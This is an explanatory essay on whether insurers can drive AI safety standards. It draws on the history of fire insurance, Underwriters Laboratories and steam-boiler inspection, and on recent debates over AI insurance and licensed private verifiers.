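# Historical precedents for insurance-driven AI safety standards: fire insurance, Underwriters Laboratories, boiler inspection and crash testing

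## The historical argument for insuring AI

Insurance-driven safety standards are safety rules that insurers write, fund or enforce because they bear the cost when an accident happens. The usual examples come from the United States, where fire insurers paid to test electrical equipment, boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect steam boilers, and car insurers paid for crash tests. In recent years a group of entrepreneurs and policy researchers has used this history to argue that insurers could do the same for artificial intelligence. Insurers would work out which safeguards an AI company needs, check that it has them, and charge it more or refuse to cover it if it does not.

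An insurer takes on a policyholder's possible losses for a fee, called a premium. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burned house, while liability insurance pays for harm the policyholder does to others. The difference matters for AI because much of the harm that worries people would fall on outsiders, and a company has little reason to insure against harming them unless a court could make it pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on the most capable AI models that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

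### How an insurer can reduce accidents

An insurer's influence on safety begins with underwriting, its decision whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price. *Outsourcing Regulation*, by the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), describes in detail what can follow from that decision, and they later condensed their account for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The simplest tool is price. An owner who can prove that a building has sprinklers pays less. To find out who qualifies for a lower price, insurers require long application forms and sometimes carry out inspections. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how a landfill was built. Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, and they can cancel the policy and refuse the claim if the policyholder lied on the application.

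Insurers also influence whole industries by pooling their loss records, jointly funding safety research and lobbying for laws, as American car insurers did for compulsory airbags. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) lists engagement with public regulators as one of seven categories of liability insurers' activities. This complicates any claim that insurers offer an alternative to government, because insurers that lobby get their results through the law.

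Insurance can also make people take less care to avoid a loss, an effect called moral hazard. Suppose a warehouse worth $1 million has a 2 percent chance of burning down in any year, and sprinklers costing $6,000 a year would halve that chance. An uninsured owner expects to lose $20,000 a year, or $10,000 with sprinklers, so the sprinklers are worth buying. If the owner then buys full cover at a flat $20,000 a year, sprinklers still cost $6,000 but save the owner nothing, so the owner is better off without them. The insurer can restore the incentive by inspecting the building and charging only $10,000 if it has sprinklers. The owner would then reinstall them, making the warehouse as safe as it was without insurance.

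To make it safer than that, the insurer has to correct an existing mistake or gap. Suppose the owner believes the chance of fire is only 0.5 percent. Without insurance, the owner expects sprinklers to save $2,500 a year and does not buy them. A $10,000 premium discount would change that decision. But owners this optimistic, whose precautions insurance could improve most, will also think the insurance overpriced and may not buy it unless a lender, a customer or a law requires it.

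Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers pass this higher test by reducing harm below what it would be without insurance. Cristian Trout, a policy researcher, uses the same test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), with markets, liability and self-interest, but no insurance, as the baseline.

### Who argues from history

The argument began to circulate with *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang. The three founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly the same month and sells certification and liability insurance for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Kvist told Fortune (2025) that the story of American progress is also a story of insurance, citing Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer (one owned by its policyholders),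 the product-testing firm Underwriters Laboratories and the car insurers' crash tests. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he said.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist make a stronger version of the argument in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article for the news site Transformer. They write that Franklin dealt with Philadelphia's fires "not through regulation but through market incentives". They expect government rules on AI to be too broad or to go out of date quickly. Insurers, by contrast, lose money if they misjudge a risk, and they want the technology to spread because every company that adopts it is a possible customer. The pressure on AI companies would come through sales, because a small AI firm needs insurance to win a contract with a large business and needs certain safeguards to get the insurance.

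As an early sign of this, they cite Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to cover customers' copyright claims over its AI tools, which competitors copied within months. Microsoft was backing its own product with its own money, so the episode shows that buyers value a guarantee, but not that an outside insurer made anyone change a product. The small vendors that bought policies to match such promises are a more relevant example, though the article gives no figures for them.

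Gregory C. Allen argues more broadly that insurance has been the "load-bearing regulator" of risky American industries for more than a century. He makes the claim in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that covers events up to early August 2026. On his account, a new technology starts to injure people faster than legislatures can write rules, insurers attach conditions to their policies, and businesses accept the conditions because they can hardly operate without cover. Over time the conditions become the industry's normal practice.

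Allen applies this even to fire and building rules. Private bodies write these as model codes, which bind only where a government adopts them. He says states and towns almost always adopt them, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices to match.

Some of Allen's own examples depend on the law more than the phrase suggests. Employers carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries on the job, because states require it. Nuclear power also depended on legislation. Allen records that private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at a price the utilities could pay until Congress provided a federal guarantee in 1957, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists nuclear power among the developments that insurance enabled.

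Most of these people also have a stake in the conclusion. AIUC writes the standard, arranges the audits and sells the policy. Trout was consulting for the company when the Transformer article appeared and later listed it as his affiliation, although AIUC did not fund his longer study. Fathom, the nonprofit that funded Allen, developed one of the policies he recommends. These interests are a good reason to check the history against founding records and accident figures, though they don't make it wrong.

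### What the scholars dispute

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate safety better than government, and sometimes already do, because they have better information and stronger incentives. An agency inspects a small sample of what it regulates and faces no penalty for a badly judged rule, while a court sees only the facts that the parties present. An insurer has records of thousands of losses and goes out of business if it misreads them. It can also let a factory choose whichever is cheaper, reducing its risk to earn a discount or paying a higher premium, where a regulator has to issue a single command.

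They do not think every kind of insurance does this well. A health insurer pays when a faulty product injures someone, but it does not know which products its customers buy. The manufacturer's liability insurer asks about design, materials and quality control. For AI, this would favour insurance held by AI companies over insurance held by the public.

Much of the case is reasoning about what insurers can do and have an incentive to do, supported by examples of what they offer. The most direct statistical support in the Cato Institute version concerns workers' compensation. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite "some direct evidence" that adjusting an employer's premium to its injury record made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. However, this evidence comes from a line of insurance where injuries are frequent and the law requires employers to take part.

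Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, rejected this view in 2022. They called it the "regulation thesis", a term Trout has since adopted. They accept that insurers inspect, set conditions and vary their prices, but argue that these measures almost always only hold down the extra risk that insurance itself creates, as the discount did for the first warehouse owner. They call this damage control. They think insurers face too many obstacles to push risk much lower, and that it is over-optimistic to propose using compulsory insurance against police misconduct, gun violence or AI harms.

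Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence includes insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information. He also says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm on balance. The open questions are how often, by how much and under what conditions. If that is right, a list of things insurers have done cannot settle these questions without an estimate of the accidents that would have happened otherwise.

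Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, apply the sceptical case to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They reason largely from cyber insurance, which they judge to have done little to make policyholders more secure. Insurers lack loss records because companies can leave many AI incidents unreported. Few insurers employ people who could audit an AI system, and brokers and clients will press them to keep any assessment light. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work. Under these conditions, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to reduce their clients' exposure to lawsuits, for instance by bringing in lawyers early, and to leave the systems about as risky as before.

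They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to count. They also concede that government regulators would struggle with many of the same problems, so their argument does not show that an agency would do better. But it is a reason to want compulsory incident reporting, whichever side is right.

### AI insurance in 2026

On April 23, 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. The broadest wording, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. In July, the organisation that drafts standard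 policy language for American insurers confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

The 80 percent figure counts permissions, which insurers need not use. AIG, one of the companies that filed, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

Specialist insurers have moved in the opposite direction, but their policies are small compared with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks.

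These specialist insurers are the closest AI has to the historical model. AIUC insures only companies that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers retest them every quarter. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse.

Allen describes the wider market as "regulating by withdrawal". The phrase fits the economics, since a business that loses its cover has to bear its own losses, which removes the moral hazard and may make it more cautious. But it overstates the regulation, because nobody inspects the business's systems or tells it which precautions are worth paying for, and that advice is most of what the advocates hope to get from insurers.

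Allen gives three reasons why insurers have pulled back. First, a defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies together, and insurance works by spreading losses that do not all happen at once. Second, the size of a claim is hard to predict. False output from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. Third, insurers cannot see how their customers use AI.

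Abraham is less worried about whether AI is insurable. In May 2026 he and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, argued that such worries will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should follow. This is consistent with his doubts about regulation by insurance, because a market can pay claims reliably for decades without making anyone safer.

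To address the information problem, Allen proposes independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by government to certify whether AI developers meet safety goals. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 allowing up to five of them in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Their certification will count as evidence in court. Critics object that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory insurance instead.

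### Four questions for each precedent

How much a historical case supports any of these plans depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Who acted first?** If engineers, a city or a legislature had already written the safety rules, the insurers may deserve credit for spreading them but not for inventing them.
2. **What did the insurer do?** Inspecting a boiler is a different activity from paying for research or lobbying for a law, and a success with one says little about the others.
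3. **What would have happened without it?** This is the counterfactual, and it is the hardest of the four to answer. Accidents often fall for several reasons at once, such as better materials and new laws, so a falling accident rate after an insurer's arrival is weak evidence. A comparison of similar places or firms with and without the insurer is much stronger.
4. **Does AI offer the same conditions?** An insurer learns from losses that are frequent, visible and limited in size, and it can enforce a standard only if it can check compliance and the customer needs the policy. Self-driving cars may meet most of these conditions. A general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use in ways their insurers cannot observe meets few of them so far.

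## Fire insurance and Underwriters Laboratories: what founding records and codes show

Philadelphia had fire laws for more than half a century before it had a fire insurer. In 1696 the provincial legislature set fines for letting a chimney get dirty enough to catch fire and required every homeowner to keep a bucket and a long swab ready. In *Harmony Fire Co. v. Trustees of Fire Assn*, an 1860 Pennsylvania court opinion, Justice Read listed the measures that followed. Legislators limited the gunpowder a house could hold and regulated bakehouses and coopers' shops. The city bought a fire engine in 1718, and after a large fire in 1730 it taxed residents to pay for three more engines and 400 leather buckets. Building rules were also older than the insurer. *An act for regulating party-walls, buildings and partition-fences*, which covered the walls that neighbouring houses share, dates from 1720.

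Franklin's first contribution was a volunteer brigade, the Union Fire Company, which he and his neighbours formed after another serious fire in 1736. Its articles limited it to 25 members, each of whom kept two leather buckets and four linen bags. If a member's house was in danger, the others would pack his belongings into the bags while two of them guarded the doors against thieves. Four similar companies had formed by 1747.

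The insurer grew out of these brigades, so it cannot have created them. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's article *Philadelphia Contributionship*, the Union Fire Company's members planned an insurance scheme but gave it up in 1751 because they were too few to raise the capital. Early the next year, 75 leading citizens subscribed to a larger version, the Philadelphia Contributionship for the Insurance of Houses from Loss by Fire. They based its rules on those of a London insurer.

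Trout and colleagues call the Contributionship America's first fire insurance mutual. It was the first to last, but the historian Dalit Baranoff identifies an earlier one, the Friendly Society of Charleston, South Carolina, which opened in 1735 and closed in 1741 after a major fire. The Friendly Society faced the same problem of simultaneous losses that Allen describes for widely used AI models.

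### What the Contributionship asked of a house

The Contributionship set specific safety conditions. Its directors would not insure a house until a surveyor had examined it, and the first two surveyors were among the city's leading master builders. According to the Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, they recorded the materials, the thickness of the party walls, and whether the roof had a trap door and railings, which counted as fire precautions. A brick house with nine-inch party walls and a railed roof got the best rate, and a wooden house with plastered wooden partitions got the worst. In 1768 the directors told their clerk not to send a surveyor to any house outside the city until the owner had installed the rails and the trap door.

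The following year they stopped insuring wooden buildings. Policyholders also had a reason to be careful, because they paid a deposit for a seven-year policy and got it back if they had no fire.

The company's reach is harder to measure. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Browse Selected Surveys* dates survey number 20 to June 1752 and number 679 to November 1761, and a surviving plaque from about 1775 carries policy number 1906. These are running totals, so they overstate how many houses were insured at any one time. Still, the company was important in a city of around 15,000 people, and it had no competitor there until 1784.

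The encyclopedia credits the Philadelphia Contributionship's refusal to insure wooden buildings with changing the look of Philadelphia, as brick row houses replaced wooden ones. That may be partly right, but the company's later conduct suggests that refusal was not enough. Its *Timeline* records that in 1795, twenty-six years after the company's ban, it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to prohibit wooden buildings in crowded districts, presumably because people were still putting them up. In April of that year the legislature authorised the city to prevent new wooden buildings east of Tenth Street, and the city passed an ordinance against them within certain limits. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Franklin solved Philadelphia's fires "not through regulation", since the company he helped to found asked for regulation.

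One reason to want a law is that customers can leave an insurer whose rules they dislike. In 1784 the Contributionship's policyholders voted not to insure houses with trees in front, because the trees could feed a fire and get in the way of the hoses. Members who wanted to keep their trees set up its first competitor, the Mutual Assurance Company, known as the Green Tree, which insured such houses at no extra charge. The Contributionship dropped its ban in 1810 and its surcharge for trees in 1823. Competition from the Green Tree was enough to undo the rule, though it is unclear whether the trees were much of a hazard.

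The company has kept its records since the beginning, so the order of events and the directors' intentions are unusually well documented. But its lists of surveys and rates don't show how it affected fires, because measuring that would require comparing how often insured and uninsured houses of the same kind burned. Fires did continue, including one in 1850 that destroyed 354 buildings near the Delaware River.

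### The insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories

In the nineteenth century, competition made it hard for American fire insurers to stay solvent. Baranoff explains that they set premiums based on their short-term costs, which left too little money for a fire that might destroy a city centre once in a generation. The New York fire of 1835 bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 local fire insurers. After the Chicago fire of 1871, 68 insurers failed and policyholders there recovered only about 40 percent of what they were owed.

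Fire insurance prices became adequate in the 1880s, when insurers' agents formed local boards that fixed rates. The boards could also afford to inspect property on a large scale, and some began charging owners more for particular defects, such as missing fire doors. Price-fixing cartels therefore helped spread discounts and penalties based on safety. By 1906, 19 states had tried to outlaw these cartels.

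These organised insurers hired William Merrill, a young electrical engineer. He had been inspecting wiring for Boston's fire insurers, who turned down his proposal for a service to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, miles of new wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history that draws on the historian Scott Gabriel Knowles, recounts that insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. The fair's director responded by improving the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. Insurers brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring, and they wrote the policies at least partly because of his work. This is about the clearest case of insurers' leverage in this history, although it involved a single customer that badly needed cover.

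In 1894 Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a Chicago fire station, with $350 of equipment and backing from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers. In his first report, he found that an asbestos paper was fireproof, as its maker claimed, but absorbed moisture and could not serve as insulation. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute, and in 1895 Merrill's small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. The bureau later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

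Manufacturers sometimes changed their products as a result. Merrill remembered worrying that experts in the East would harshly criticise his first sprinkler reports, but makers of the sprinklers he had faulted visited the laboratory and began making the improvements.

### From a test to a legal requirement

Switches were among the first products that insurers asked Merrill to test, and they can show how a private test acquired legal force. By the 1910s, a manufacturer would apply to UL, describe its switch and send in samples. Testing took about a month on average in 1916, and roughly half of all products passed. Merrill gave the final say to councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, which Knowles considers an important step in the history of American risk prevention. UL then sent favourable results to insurers. From 1906 it also ran a label service, whose inspectors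 visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples.

Up to this point, a builder could install an unlisted switch. An insurer might charge more or refuse cover, but that made no difference to an owner without insurance. By Baranoff's figures, about 40 percent of the property that burned in the United States in 1890 was uninsured.

Those owners became legally bound by safety rules through model codes. The best known is the National Electrical Code, the building wiring rules published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body that Merrill once led. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, reported that the code had the force of law in most jurisdictions and that municipal building codes often incorporated UL's own standards. Once a city adopted such rules, its inspector could enforce them against everyone, insured or not. Large retailers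 also wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders, which made it very hard to sell an electrical appliance without a UL listing.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), created in 1970, adopted hundreds of private standards in its early years. According to Cheit, it did so indiscriminately, including some that were essentially defunct, and its rules on matters such as toilet seats damaged its reputation. An outdated private standard can do little harm while it is voluntary, but someone has to check that it is still worth following before a government makes it compulsory.

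It is unclear how many fires these efforts prevented. UL (2019) notes that American fire losses reached a record $521 million in 1922, twenty-eight years after Merrill opened his laboratory. But that figure is not adjusted for inflation, or for the country's growth and the wiring of its buildings over the same period.

A property insurer's losses also leave out some harms. According to UL's own history, the laboratory and the National Board helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos resisted fire very well, and the deaths later caused by inhaling it did not add to fire insurers' losses. Similarly, an insurer that covers only a building pays nothing for the people who die when it burns. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Fire Escapes* traces the first municipal fire escape law in the United States, passed in 1876, to the chief engineer of Philadelphia's fire department,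 who acted mainly because of deadly factory fires.

### Whether private standards are weaker

Cheit, a political scientist, compared private and government safety standards for four hazards that had both: grain elevator explosions, aircraft fires, woodstoves and gas space heaters. UL wrote the private woodstove standard, and the NFPA wrote those for grain elevators and aircraft fires. Cheit deliberately chose private bodies with good reputations and left out trade associations' committees where he could, so his results show roughly the best that private standard-setting can do.

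Government standards were usually stricter than private ones, and sometimes excessive, but agencies tended to issue them late, often after a disaster, and seldom revised them. Private bodies started earlier and kept adjusting their rules. UL had more than 500 published standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973.

Between 1976 and 1987, 273 grain elevator explosions killed 146 people. A small blast shakes settled dust into the air, where it fuels a much larger one, so an owner can try to prevent sparks, clean up the dust, or do both. The NFPA had a standard more than fifty years before OSHA considered writing one. Its committee was strict on technical matters but avoided any serious dust control requirement, which the industry did not want. OSHA did require dust control, after nearly ten years of work, and Cheit judged that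 the benefits would probably exceed the costs.

These private bodies weren't insurers, so the comparison provides little evidence about what insurers would have demanded on their own. It does suggest that experts who write rules with an industry will be quick and technically competent, but will tend to leave out the precautions that interfere most with the industry's business. A government that relies on such rules for AI should check them for missing precautions.

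### Who should pay for testing AI

Supporters of independent verification organizations, licensed private bodies that would certify AI developers, cite UL as proof that a private certifier can earn the public's trust. They say that private verifiers will understand AI better than an agency can, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. The proposal comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and from Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

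Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws the opposite lesson in AI Frontiers. He argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who paid when it was wrong. Manufacturers can safely pay for its tests today, he says, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a safe one. Much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never bought it. A developer choosing among competing verifiers would therefore look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

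UL's finances fit this account only in part. Its founding backers included manufacturers, who by 1916 were already paying for tests whether or not their products passed. UL separated financially from the National Board in 1917, after correspondence in which a Board official worried about being drawn into lawsuits over test results. Merrill complained that the insurers were exaggerating how much they contributed. UL's greatest early growth came around and after the split, from 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

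However, insurers kept much of their influence after they stopped funding UL. They still sat on the councils that approved its findings, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. Manufacturers also had little chance to find a laboratory with easier standards, at least by the 1980s, because many of UL's rivals tested to UL's standards. Who approved the results may therefore have been a more important safeguard than who paid for the tests. AI developers could likewise pay for testing if people who stood to lose money from a bad certificate had to approve the results.

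Weil would go further and require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer or hire a specialist to do so, and would reassess after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay claims, which requires much less knowledge of AI than judging a model's safety. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums.

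Weil expects competition to make insurers price the more likely harms accurately. But competition led fire insurers to neglect rare, enormous losses. He accepts that premiums will not reflect extreme catastrophes, which would bankrupt the insurer anyway. He proposes other measures for those, including public oversight and a system in which every frontier developer pays a share if one of them causes a disaster.

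Verification advocates would address the conflict of interest through licensing, with a government body revoking the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that a government able to spot bad technical judgments would have much less need for private verifiers. His objection is fair but perhaps too strong, because checking a sample of verifiers' reports takes fewer experts than examining every developer, and his own plan also relies on officials to oversee the extreme risks.

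Legislators have so far taken up verification rather than compulsory insurance. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, according to BillTrack50. It would also override some state laws on AI audits and incident reports. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for these developers at $5 billion in revenue and says the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. An earlier draft, described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, would have shielded verifiers from liability, removing one of the main costs of approving an unsafe developer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees, where it remained in early September.

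California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut's pilot is more cautious, because certification will not fully protect a company. The state's consumer protection department will approve the verifiers.

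## Boiler inspection: what explosion counts and comparisons show

Underwriters Laboratories mostly tested goods before anyone bought them, while boiler insurers regularly inspected machines already in use to see how they were wearing. Nineteenth-century factories, mines, hotels and riverboats relied on steam boilers, closed metal vessels in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980), quotes an account of a boiler that brought down a bobbin factory beside a school, burying 25 children and killing eight. Many of the people at risk, like these children, were not the owner's customers.

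### Why boilers burst

Edward Marten, chief engineer of an English boiler insurer, collected reports of 1,046 explosions. In an 1866 paper, later reprinted in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, he gave a cause for 649 of them. About 60 percent of these came from faults in the boiler itself, such as corrosion, weak construction or internal tubes that collapsed. Another 137 (21 percent) came from excess pressure, sometimes because someone had wedged or overweighted the safety valve. Most of the rest came from too little water or a build-up of mineral scale.

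An inspector could find many of the faults in the first group. Marten considered corrosion the greatest danger but thought "moderate vigilance" would usually detect it. The main exception was corrosion behind the brickwork that supported the boiler, where some flues were too narrow for a man to enter. Inspection was less useful against careless operation, since an attendant could put a brick on the safety valve after the inspector left.

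Inspectors also had to know what to look for, and for decades many people misunderstood why boilers burst. A popular theory was that steam split into explosive gases. In the 1830s the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers disproved the theory in experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that few people on the rivers read the results until the Patent Office circulated a summary in 1849. An English jury still accepted the gas theory in 1866.

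### Manchester and Hartford

Organised boiler inspection began in Manchester in 1855, when the engineer William Fairbairn founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid a fee for regular inspections and advice. The association refused to sell insurance because it thought cover would make owners careless (moral hazard). But owners wanted cover, and from 1859 competitors sold it together with inspection. In 1864 the association relented and accepted financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

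Insurers had trouble inspecting boilers thoroughly. Bartrip reports that some owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer, with so little at stake, sometimes did not bother to do it. Other owners would not stop production long enough for an inspector to get inside the boiler, so the insurer had to drop the customer or inspect only the outside.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought combined boiler inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866. According to HSB, as the company is now known, its founders cared more about preventing explosions than about paying for them. They saw insurance as a reason for owners to accept inspection and as a guarantee that the inspector would do it well. In the early days, $4,000 of cover on a two-boiler plant cost about $40 a year. Around the company's fiftieth anniversary, Frank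 Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that inspection cost about half of a boiler insurer's premium income.

A surviving report by Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) describes an inspection of two boilers owned by its customer, the city of Fort Worth, Texas. The inspector checked the plates and tubes for scale and corrosion, the internal braces for tightness, and the seams for leaks, and found nothing wrong.

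Inspectors often found defects. In November 1889, according to *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's magazine, they visited 9,204 boilers and examined 3,552 of them inside and out. Over that whole year they reported 105,187 defects, considered 8,420 of them dangerous and condemned 478 boilers. By 1915 the annual count had reached 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. The dangerous defects included 453 overloaded safety valves, so inspectors caught some careless operation as well as wear.

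These figures show a great deal of work, which very likely prevented some explosions, but they don't show how many. Hartford Steam Boiler also counted deaths from boiler explosions across the country, relying largely on newspapers. It recorded 254 in 1886, 264 in 1887, 331 in 1888 and 304 in 1889. The number of boilers was probably growing too, so the rise does not mean that inspection was failing.

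### Comparing insured and uninsured boilers

Insured boilers could burst much less often than uninsured ones even if inspection did nothing, so the obvious test, comparing their explosion rates, cannot show on its own that inspection works. An invented example can illustrate this.

Suppose a country has 100,000 boilers, of which 60,000 are well kept and 40,000 are neglected. Each year, one in 10,000 of the well-kept boilers and one in 1,000 of the neglected ones explode. The total is 46 explosions a year, close to Britain's recorded average of 48 in the 1860s. Suppose also that insurers cover 20,000 boilers, all of them well kept, and that their inspections prevent nothing. Two insured boilers explode each year, a rate of 1 per 10,000. Of the other 80,000, 44 explode, a rate of 5.5 per 10,000. Insured boilers appear more than five times as safe, entirely because of which owners bought insurance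 and which boilers the insurers accepted.

There is good evidence of both kinds of selection. A parliamentary committee heard in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection or insurance were those whose managers already cared about safety. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the committee that he could not shut down a bad boiler, only refuse to renew its policy. Some of the boilers he refused stayed in use, and a few exploded. In a comparison of insured and uninsured boilers, those explosions would count against the uninsured group and make the insurer look better.

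Hartford was also selective. It had 2,500 boilers in its care and accepted only those that "have been put in good repair", according to a company report quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869). This rule improved safety whenever an owner repaired a dangerous boiler to qualify for cover. A fair test would have to count the repaired boilers separately from those that were sound to begin with, and follow the rejected ones too.

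### Britain's voluntary system

Deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, the insurers' first full decade. They then fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, even though boiler use was growing quickly. Bartrip suggests possible reasons, including private inspection, stronger steel, better riveting, improved medical care and an 1880 law that made it easier for injured workers to sue, but he does not estimate how much each contributed.

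He is clearer about the limits of private inspection. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but in 1870 they made up less than a fifth of the total, so the system could not control explosions nationally. Owners also had little to fear from the courts, because injured workers rarely won damages. A boilermaker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much" except the people hurt.

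The insurers and inspection bodies opposed compulsory inspection. Fairbairn had founded the Manchester association partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". In 1869, board members of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against a bill that would have made inspection compulsory, and its sponsors withdrew it. The chairman of the committee that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871 also sat on the Manchester association's own committee. Parliament's 1882 Act required owners to report explosions and allowed officials to investigate them, but it did not require boiler inspections.

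Bartrip concludes that private inspection "almost certainly" delayed government action. Any estimate of the lives insurers saved has to count this delay against them, because compulsory inspection might have reached the four-fifths of boilers that private inspection did not cover. The British boiler companies used their influence to keep safety measures voluntary, whereas American car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

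### Federal law on the steamboats

The US Congress regulated steamboat boilers before the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler existed. Several states had tried first, beginning with Alabama in 1826, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that their laws covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed the first federal Act that July.

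The Act of 1838 required inspections but set no standard for them. Local judges appointed the inspectors. Boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection, and they lived on these fees, so they had a reason to be lenient. The Act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

The Act of 1852 was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. The government now paid the inspectors, who also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with.

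The table below is calculated from the annual rates and traffic estimates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 22.8 | 273 |
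| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10.0 | 81 |
| 1844–47 | 43 | 342 | 9.6 | 76 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 18 | 346 | 2.2 | 42 |

Historians disagree about how much of this improvement the law caused. John Burke, a historian of technology, argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that federal regulation succeeded in protecting the public after owners' self-interest had failed to do so. The evidence for a crisis was the death toll, which the historian Louis Hunter put at about 3,270 nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

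Langlois and colleagues object that a count of deaths ignores how fast river traffic was growing. They argue that steamboats were getting safer from the beginning relative to the distance they travelled. They fitted a trend to the rates for 1825 to 1860, allowing for the age of the boats and how crowded they were, and tested whether explosions fell below it after each Act. They found no detectable difference after the 1838 law but a sharp drop after the 1852 law. Their projections imply that there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the 47 or so that occurred.

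The two sides are therefore closer on the 1852 Act than they first appear. The table gives Burke some further support, because the explosion rate changed little between 1839 and 1852 and then fell by more than two-thirds. But deaths rose part of the way back after 1857, as the explosions that still happened killed more people.

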